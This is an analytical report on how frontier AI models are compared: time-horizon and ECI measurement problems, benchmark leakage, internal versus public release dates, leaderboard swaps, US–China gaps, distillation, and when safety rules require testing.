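METR's suite has a different kind of ceiling. Horizons have no maximum, but no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this was twice the previous leader's horizon after only two months, and that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real.

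With so few hard tasks left, the result starts to depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to failure on long ones, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve slopes more gently, which moves the crossing point to longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better.

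METR also found that, until 3 March 2026, its calculation mistakenly included an extra term that made every curve too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. Earlier comparisons would therefore have overstated a frontier model's lead over one further back by up to six weeks.

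### Questions that reach the training data

Developers train their models on text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, so a model can score well because the answers were in its training data. The risk grows as a benchmark gets older. A public test from last year has had more chances to enter the training data of a model trained this autumn than that of a rival model released six months ago. This leakage can add to the advantage that a recent release already has. Agents with web access may also find the answers during the test.

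One check is to rescore a model without the public questions, as METR did with its time-horizon suite, where about 15% of tasks are public. For most models, the horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, equivalent to a little over three months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

Leakage is a less likely explanation for the drop than it first seems. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks that involve optimizing something step by step. METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon.

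The comparison can't settle the matter, because removing RE-Bench removes a skill as well as some public questions. The longer lags of open-weight models on private benchmarks are hard to interpret for the same reason. It makes sense to use the 12-hour figure if you trust Anthropic's answer, but if you don't, you have a reason to prefer the 7-hour one. In early 2026, this choice changed the gap between Anthropic and its rivals by more than most of the leads people were arguing about.

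## How do unreleased models change the comparison?

Even with a perfect test, testers can rank only the models they can access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 5 ECI points behind it, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. But Anthropic's staff had already been using versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably about as good as GPT-5.5 Pro, for two months.

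### What holds a model back

Release delay distorts a comparison only when it differs between developers, and it can differ for several reasons.

Safety testing is one common cause of delay before a model's release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of attempts to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards, in which Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours altogether. scaling01 guesses that because American developers test more thoroughly, the real US lead over China could be about a month longer than release dates suggest.

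Product work can delay a release even after a developer has shown a model's scores, as it may have with OpenAI's o3. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Moonshot let people use Kimi K3 through its own service from the day it announced the model, but published the weights eleven days later. The lag was eleven days longer for anyone who needed the weights. Many of them still couldn't run the model, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips).

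Computing capacity matters because a developer needs chips both to serve customers and to train its next model. *OpenAI Completes GPT-5.5 'Spud' Pretraining, Reportedly Halts Sora for Compute*, from gentic.news, repeats a social media commentator's claim that OpenAI canceled its video model, Sora, to free capacity for the GPT-5.5 launch. That is weak evidence, but developers do have to divide limited capacity between competing uses.

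The law can delay or even reverse a release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

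A model can also have different release dates in different countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest overall rate of any company studied. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days late, at a time when the model had the highest ECI score in the world. European programmers did not have to wait, because Anthropic did not delay the API (the interface through which other software uses a model) in the EU.

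Finally, a developer may prefer not to release a model. *AI Researchers' Views* reports interviews with researchers about models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. One participant expected developers to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs, because the large models would be too expensive to run and rivals could distill from them too. These few people's expectations don't show how often developers withhold models today.

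### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro

Developers rarely publish the date a model became available internally, but Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff got "the first early version" on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, because it did not want to make the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers generally available.

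On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one new model, so Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with new classifiers that detect requests about subjects like hacking and biology and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

For the rival model, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) confirms the release on 23 April and says that GPT-5.5 Pro reached the API a day later. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0 in its mid-2026 table, and scaling01 estimates 161 for Mythos Preview. With three nearly equal scores, the comparison comes down to dates:

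| Date used for Anthropic | What happened that day | Anthropic's position relative to GPT-5.5 Pro's release |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff could use an early Mythos Preview | 58 days ahead |
| 7 April | Selected organisations could use Mythos Preview | 16 days ahead |
| 9 June | Anyone could use Fable 5 | 47 days behind |

The 47-day deficit is the only figure that compares two general releases. It is the right figure for customers, although they lost Fable 5 again after three days. Counting from the day the government lifted its controls, Anthropic was at least 68 days behind.

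The 58-day lead is unfair to OpenAI because it compares Anthropic's internal date with OpenAI's public one. If OpenAI's staff could use GPT-5.5 Pro d days before its release, then

Anthropic's internal lead = 58 − d days

OpenAI hasn't published d. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a passage in OpenAI's system card about internal use of a pre-final GPT-5.5, so d is probably more than zero. If d was 42 days, as for Mythos Preview, Anthropic was 16 days ahead. If it was six months, as for GPT-4, OpenAI was ahead by about four months.

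According to the late-March report about Sora, OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-5.5 (pretraining is the long first stage of training). If OpenAI had only just finished, d was at most about a month and Anthropic's internal lead was at least four weeks. But the report may have come out well after pretraining ended, so these bounds may not hold.

The 7 April date is firmer than the February one. The version that staff received in February may have been weaker, which is one reason scaling01 also uses the April date. Anthropic took its published scores from the final snapshot of the model unless it stated otherwise, and METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before the announcement. Anthropic therefore had a model of this quality no later than 7 April, and OpenAI no later than 23 April. These dates don't establish which company had one first.

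Mythos Preview's score is even less certain than its date. Anthropic published a score only on its own variant of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and warned that the numbers aren't directly comparable with public ones. scaling01's converted score has a 90% interval from 158 to 166. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the result. It also suspects errors in Ramez Naam's conversion, which produced the figure of 161 that scaling01 cites in support.

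At 14 points a year, each ECI point represents 26 days of progress. If Mythos Preview's true score was 158, it was about 86 days of progress behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 58-day lead becomes a four-week deficit. The choice of date shifts the comparison by 105 days in total, while the interval for Mythos Preview's score is 8 points wide, equivalent to about 209 days of progress.

### How long do developers usually wait?

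Published estimates of the usual delay are vague. Epoch AI refers to "weeks or months" between the end of training and a model's announcement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the same range for how long companies use their best models internally before a possible release.

Only a few models have a reported delay between internal availability and release. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months, according to Pistillo, and Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for six weeks before its limited release. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only that the company had trained it nine to twelve months before he was writing in early 2025. Anthropic had released two versions by then, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not specify which he meant, so the delay could have been anywhere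 from two to nine months.

GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are a poor sample because both were unusually large steps that made their developers cautious, so developers may hold back routine upgrades for much less time. Pistillo finds signs that staff used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release, but gives no dates.

The time that outside testers get with a model before release could serve as a lower limit on the delay. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these testing periods, but leaves out every model whose period is unknown and warns that the rest may not be representative. Claude Opus 4.6 did the paper's research, with human spot checks and corrections.

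Even complete disclosure wouldn't always produce a single date for an unreleased model. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training, and more people adopted them over time. Because the model was still changing, an internal date is of little use without a score for the version staff had on that day.

Developers have reasons to keep this information private. News of a training run well before release would help competitors plan, and a visible shift of computing power towards internal use could push them to speed up their own research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss both risks and note that no standard procedure exists for reporting on internal models. They think auditors and regulators could receive the sensitive details first, and the public some of them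 after a short delay. The delayed information would be enough to compare past models, since a date is still useful months later.

### Is the gap between internal and public models growing?

A developer's public models lag behind its internal ones by the release delay plus the release age. Anthropic's release age averaged 32 days over the 14 months to August 2026. If its typical release delay were 42 days, as it was for Mythos Preview, its public models would lag behind its internal ones by about two and a half months on average.

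*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from summer 2026, guesses that public models will probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months. Just before Anthropic released Fable 5, its lag was at least 104 days, counting from when its staff first used Mythos Preview. That fits the guess, but it was an exceptional case.

The essay says earlier lags were fairly harmless, since outsiders lost little by using a slightly older model for a few weeks. It predicts longer lags because governments are becoming more involved and stronger models need more vetting. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the same concern and adds that delaying a public release doesn't slow work inside the company. Staff can use the unreleased model to build its successor, so the public falls further behind.

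One argument against a growing gap is that developers need revenue and an unreleased model earns little. Mythos Preview was also purely internal for only six weeks, compared with six months for GPT-4. GovAI found that delays and non-releases in the EU and UK have generally become less common. *Model access for third-parties* gave a chance of perhaps 10% to its most pessimistic scenario, that Mythos-level models would be the last that anyone could buy. That didn't happen, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scores well above that level, in September.

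Part of the disagreement comes from whether people measure the gap in months or in capability. GPT-4's six-month gap came when progress was slower. At 6 ECI points a year, the rate for models that don't reason at length, six months corresponds to 3 points. At today's 14 points a year, the six weeks until Mythos Preview's limited release correspond to 1.6 points, and the fifteen weeks until Fable 5 correspond to 4. Measured in capability, the gap is therefore smaller than GPT-4's if it ends at the limited release but larger if it ends at the general release.

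If AI speeds up AI research, the capability gap between unreleased and released models could widen even if the delay before release stays constant. *Model access for third-parties* uses a forecast in which the best internal models speed up software research 84-fold by February 2029, while models three months older speed it up only ninefold. Those numbers are highly speculative, but any forecast of accelerating progress implies a widening gap.

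Too few delays are known to establish a trend in their length. The best-supported claim is that, in the spring of 2026, the gap at Anthropic was large enough to reverse its apparent position relative to OpenAI.

### Timing a release against a rival

A developer with a finished model can time its release around a competitor's. It can wait for the competitor to launch and then retake the lead, or release early to be first. It can also publish scores for a model that customers can't use yet.

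Suppose developers A and B are equally good, improve steadily and each release a model every six months. If B always releases one day after A, B's model reflects one more day of progress, or about 0.04 ECI points. B will hold first place for all but one day of every six months. Counting days in the lead would make B look dominant, even though the two models' scores are nearly tied.

However, a developer that waits a month for a rival may give up more than half of its time at the top, because the typical lead lasts only about seven weeks. A delay of a few days is much more plausible, and it barely affects a lag measured in months.

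An announcement can shift the comparison more, because a developer can publish scores before it has finished the safeguards or found the computing capacity for a general release. OpenAI announced o3 117 days before releasing it. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores 16 days before GPT-5.5, although Anthropic's comparable general release came 47 days after GPT-5.5. This timing doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to publish before OpenAI, and Anthropic had given a different reason for the limited release. An index can reduce the effect by counting a model's scores only after its release.

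The evidence for deliberate timing is mostly that release dates fall close together. Epoch AI's table lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as both released on 5 February 2026. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 came out a week after Opus 4.7.

Some of these coincidences would happen anyway. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts 223 releases by ten developers, arriving lately at about one every four days. If releases at that rate fell at random, more than half of them would have another release on the same day, the day before or the day after:

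1 − e^(−3/4) = 53%

A same-day release by two particular developers is rarer, but still unsurprising. At the pace Segreto found for early 2026, Anthropic makes about six flagship releases in half a year and OpenAI about five. If those releases fell at random over roughly 130 working days, the two developers would share at least one date about 21% of the time. Seven developers form 21 pairs, so someone looking for suspicious matches is likely to find a few.

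Developers may also release models on similar dates because they avoid the same holidays or get new chips at about the same time. One launch can cause another even if no one has held a model back, because a team still making small improvements may release what it has when a rival launches first. This would shorten its release delay. Showing that a developer timed its launch would require internal messages, testimony from staff or proof that it moved a planned date at short notice.

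## What do changing leads and shrinking gaps show?

When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a ranking in November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that "the frontier changed hands again this week". Claude Fable 5.2 now had the best public score, but the ranking couldn't show whether Anthropic had overtaken Google that week, months earlier or not at all.

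People are also quick to conclude that a small gap means parity, that a shrinking gap will close, and that the trailing developer is copying the leader.

### First place in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index, which combines nine tests, on 27 October. Over the next three weeks the top two places changed three times:

| Date | What was new | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
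| 27 October | Version 5 of the index | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Gemini 4 Carbon (about 60) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) |

Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point for 12 days. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the model came first on only four of the nine tests, and Google had made it available only to selected users.

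Fable 5.2 led by a bigger margin, but only at its highest effort setting, where it reasons longest. At that setting, a task cost $26.54 on average, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, compared with $7.76 for Carbon. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that one setting lower, the leaders tied at 62. Effort can make a much larger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest.

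Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall but first in robotics, 3D design and long scientific tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked it first on GDPx, a benchmark of high-value professional work. A buyer could have made a case for any of the three companies that month.

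OpenAI's position also changed quickly. Its best model was 8 points behind Fable 5.2 on 9 November and 3 points behind on 17 November. Most of the earlier deficit came from comparing a new model with one from the start of September, since OpenAI's researchers can't have made up five points in eight days.

Two models can swap places even when no new model is released. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On version 5 of the index, Astra was eight points ahead, judging by the margins in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Astra was two points ahead on the ECI in September, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it three points behind on software engineering.

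### How equals trade the lead

Equally good developers that release in turn keep swapping first place, but errors in the scores make each swap less certain. Suppose the developers all improve by 14 ECI points a year and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, and

chance that the newer model scores higher = Φ(14t / 2.1)

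where t is the time between the two releases in years and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For models released ten days apart, the chance is 57%, hardly better than a coin toss. It is 71% after a month and 95% after three months.

A lasting lead is better evidence that a model is really ahead than a new one, but few leads have lasted. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead up to mid-2026, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Both models probably were ahead, because GPT-4 stayed in front while several well-funded rivals tried to match it, and o1 introduced a new way of training models to reason.

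Shorter leads don't prove that the real differences between developers have shrunk. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put the average interval between leading releases at 213 days up to 2024, 120 days in the first year or so of reasoning models and 51 days since. With 213 days between releases, a model could keep the lead for seven months only because nobody had released a competing model.

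Since November 2026, Epoch AI has estimated its index with a Bayesian model, which can give the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. This is a better statistic than rank. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty and compare models directly. Mantell and Stewart report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking would place Astra above both without showing that the estimated chance of the order being wrong is 28% for Opus 5.5 and only 1% for Fable 5.1.

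Fable 5.2's lead on the ECI was also fairly convincing when it appeared. It scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which was 67 days older. Ordinary progress over 67 days would have added about 2.6 points, so roughly half the lead was beyond what the trend predicted. Mantell and Stewart caution that this is only one data point. Eight days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) already described those two models as the top two on the index.

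### The 2.7% gap between the US and China

People also misread small gaps. In April 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published its yearly AI Index, which Caixin Global covered under the headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The evidence for near-parity was a 2.7% gap in March 2026 between Claude Opus 4.6, rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, rated about 1,464.

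The ratings come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users vote between two anonymous answers. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, in which only differences count:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's. With a 39-point lead, Opus 4.6 has a 56% chance of winning a vote, ignoring ties.

A percentage gap between such ratings has no meaning because the scale, like Celsius, has no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the models would be at 2,503 and 2,464 and the gap would fall to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. Opus 4.6 would win 56% of the votes in either case.

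Is 56% close to parity? For someone choosing a chatbot, probably yes, since the Chinese model's answer would win almost as often. As a measure of time, it looks different. Caixin Global's figures put DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400 in February 2025, 0.4% behind o1, which must have been at about 1,406. The top American rating therefore rose about 97 points in 13 months, or 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is a little over five months, which is no smaller than many of the lags that people cite as proof of a clear American lead. (The conversion is rough, because it relies on two dates and Arena's ratings can shift as new models join.)

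The same figures show the gap between the countries widening, from about 6 points in February 2025, when the American model would have won 51% of the votes, to 39 points in March 2026. "Near-parity" is an odd description of a gap that had grown more than sixfold, though the growth could just reflect which side had released a model more recently.

A gap can also be small because the test doesn't measure the abilities on which the models differ. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, the best open-weight model's deficit went from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published; the best model with published weights was 26 points behind. The new version had harder scientific tasks, and for the first time, tasks with private questions or answers made up most of the score. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score of all models on Terminal-Bench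 4.0, a coding test, but scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither 3 points nor 12 is the true gap, but the 3-point gap did not show that the models were equally capable.

Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks, but that they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to better products around Fable and partly to developers training on tasks that closely imitate public benchmarks.

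### Forecasts that the gap will close

In mid-2026, Dborin's *Prediction* looked at how far open-weight models were behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data, extended forward, reached zero on about 3 December 2026.

Dborin was half joking, and showed why by repeating the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Open-weight models lagged by an average of just under five months, and the trend was almost flat. In coding, they had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks they had fallen moderately further behind.

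The forecast date has now passed. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, which is a backward-looking measure like Dborin's. That lag was shorter than the average over 18 benchmarks but still well above zero. The score gap was also large. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5 of the index in October, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November.

A shrinking lag may not keep shrinking at the same rate. Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles. One developer finds a major advance and jumps ahead, the others work out how it was done, and the lag shrinks until the next advance. On this view, a line fitted to the lag while it is shrinking will always predict parity, but the next advance will make the lag grow again.

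They also found that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1, for example, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. If the lag kept halving, it would shrink but never reach zero. But the pattern covers only three eras, and it depends on the choice of models. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and that is a good deal more than half the time they took to match o1.

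In July 2026, scaling01 showed how much a forecast can depend on the index. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Both projections used trends up to the same month, and Kimi K3 was the newest Chinese model in each.

Gaps on the Artificial Analysis index shrink partly because scores are capped at 100, which slows a leader near the top more than a follower. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement after scaling01 stretched the scale to undo its effect. The index also gave a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks, where Dborin found open-weight models catching up fastest.

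On a scale without a maximum, two straight trend lines cross after

years until crossing = score gap / (follower's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)

A follower that gains no faster than the leader never catches up. If it gains only slightly faster, the projected catch-up date is very sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. In scaling01's estimates, Z.ai was gaining 16.2 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14.3. Z.ai's best model in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table was 8.6 points behind OpenAI's, so at those rates Z.ai would catch up in 4.5 years. It would take 3 years if Z.ai's true rate were one point a year higher, and almost 10 if it were one point lower.

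An error of one point a year is easy to make. scaling01 put Anthropic's gain at 25 points a year with Claude Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it, so one model with an estimated score changed the slope by almost seven points a year.

Extrapolating Google's trend in July gave a misleading forecast because a long wait between large models looked like slow progress. That month, scaling01 found Google already behind the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index and thought its trend didn't look good either. On 30 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra and scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The previous large model was more than seven months old, and Google's best small model had already made up about half the difference. Four weeks later, Google was in first place.

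### Why one developer follows another

When one developer reaches each level a few months after another, the second may be copying the first. Cloutier and colleagues take roughly this view. They describe rivals reverse-engineering each major advance, and say distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) makes secrets even harder to keep. scaling01's definition of distillation also includes having a stronger model grade a weaker one's answers.

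There is good reason to believe that some distillation takes place. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to Chinese developers, and thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported stronger protections against it with GPT-6.2 Astra. But nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helps. scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration in progress, and found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 considered the method weak because better training or luck could produce the same acceleration.

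Shared research could also lead two developers to the same approach. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. A rival that released a reasoning model a few months after o1 may have copied it, or may have started from the same papers and finished later. Even without knowing the leader's secrets, a follower has an easier task, because the leader has shown which approach works and the follower can skip the failed experiments.

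Hardware is another possible explanation. American developers that get the same new generation of chips at about the same time may improve together without learning anything from each other. Between the United States and China, unequal hardware is a better explanation than shared hardware. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger at 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. A developer with fewer chips could make every discovery on its own and still reach the same results months later.

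Release dates can't show why a follower trails a leader, because different causes can produce the same chart. Suppose a leader scores 150, 155 and 160 points in January, May and September, and a follower reaches each score five months later. The follower may need five months to collect the leader's outputs and train on them, or to reproduce published research. Or it may be running the same experiments independently on slower hardware.

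Release dates can sometimes rule out copying. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2, which isn't enough time to train a model on a rival's answers, so OpenAI can't have caught up by copying that model. It could still have learned from earlier Claude models.

Better evidence would come from changes in access. If a follower relies on a rival's outputs, its progress should slow when the rival blocks its access, while developers that don't rely on those outputs should be unaffected. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, but that was probably too short to have a visible effect on anyone's next model. OpenAI's stronger protections could provide a longer test if chip supplies and release schedules don't change at the same time.

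A model's answers may also contain clues about its training data. Two models can learn independently that Paris is the capital of France, but one that repeats a rival's rare mistakes or gives the rival's name as its own was probably trained on the rival's text. Its developer may have collected that text by accident, because chatbot answers are all over the internet. Account records that link large numbers of queries to a particular company would be stronger evidence, but only the developer that received the queries has them.

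Dated records from inside a developer would be the best way to identify independent progress. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of OpenAI's progress over those three years must have come from later stages of training. Perplexity then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

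If a follower published a similar record with dates, outsiders could check whether its improvement began before or after the rival's release. An improvement that began before the release can't have come from the released model's outputs. The comparison would only work between one developer's own models, because perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. It would also miss anything a developer copied after the first stage of training, when training on a rival's answers would probably help most.

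## When do developers test under current commitments and laws?

Outsiders don't know when most internal tests happen, but company promises and a few laws now determine when some of them must happen. Nearly all of these rules concern safety, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or get around its developer's controls. None of the rules requires a developer to run FrontierMath or any other particular benchmark. The rules still affect benchmark comparisons, because developers tend to publish safety results and benchmark scores together when they release a model.

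A rule can require testing at a particular event, such as a release or the first use of a model inside the company. It can require testing once training compute has multiplied by some factor or capability has jumped. Or it can require testing at fixed intervals, such as every few months.

Most current rules base the timing of tests on both events and the calendar. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties under California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

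| Rule | What starts a test or report | How often it repeats | Do internal models count? | What comes out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Release or internal use of a model well beyond those already analyzed | Every 3–6 months | Yes, if they pose significantly greater risks | Regular risk reports, plus an analysis of a new model at release or within 30 days of finding that an internal one qualifies |
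| OpenAI's framework | A coming release, an update or a suspected change in risk | A check every six months | In some cases | Results in system cards or similar reports at launch |
| EU Code of Practice | Release in the EU or a material change in risk | A check every six months for the most capable models | It mainly covers models on the EU market | A report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
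| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | No fixed interval for tests | Yes, in summaries for the state, normally every three months | A public transparency report by the day of release |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also ties testing to releases. The company assesses a model before its first external release and again if a later version is materially better. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, doesn't take effect until 2027. Some developers have published no rules for a model. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

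### Events inside and outside the company

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The date of the first review would be close to the date the model becomes available internally, which benchmark comparisons lack. But OpenAI promises results only at launch under its framework, so outsiders may never learn when the first review took place.

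Developers sometimes announce a worrying result before releasing the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, and it released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks later. A date like this is useful for one ability, but it can't place a model on an index such as the ECI.

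Anthropic's 30-day rule could make the timing of its analyses of internal models more regular. If the current rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model posed significantly greater risks than its predecessors. A decision on 24 February 2026, when staff first used the model, would have made the analysis due by 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. However, the deadline depends on when Anthropic makes that decision, so a slow decision would delay the analysis.

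The US government's voluntary framework also ties testing to release dates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the government wants access to the most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Models qualify based on a classified benchmark, so models from several developers might take the same test, which none of the rules in the table requires. But each model would be tested before its own release, and the scores wouldn't be public.

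The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Next Web adds that the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so it would not help with comparisons between American and Chinese developers.

In late September, six companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord involves outside evaluators, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work on shared standards.

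### Four times the compute or six months

Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to tie testing to fixed increases in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since replaced the multiples with judgments. Anthropic now asks whether a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, and Google DeepMind asks whether a new version is materially better.

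A fixed multiple makes sense for safety, since a developer whose models improve faster should check them more often. But it works badly for comparing developers' results, even if every developer adopts the same multiple.

Suppose two developers both test when effective compute has grown fourfold since the last test, or after six months if that comes first. If a developer's effective compute multiplies by g each year, then

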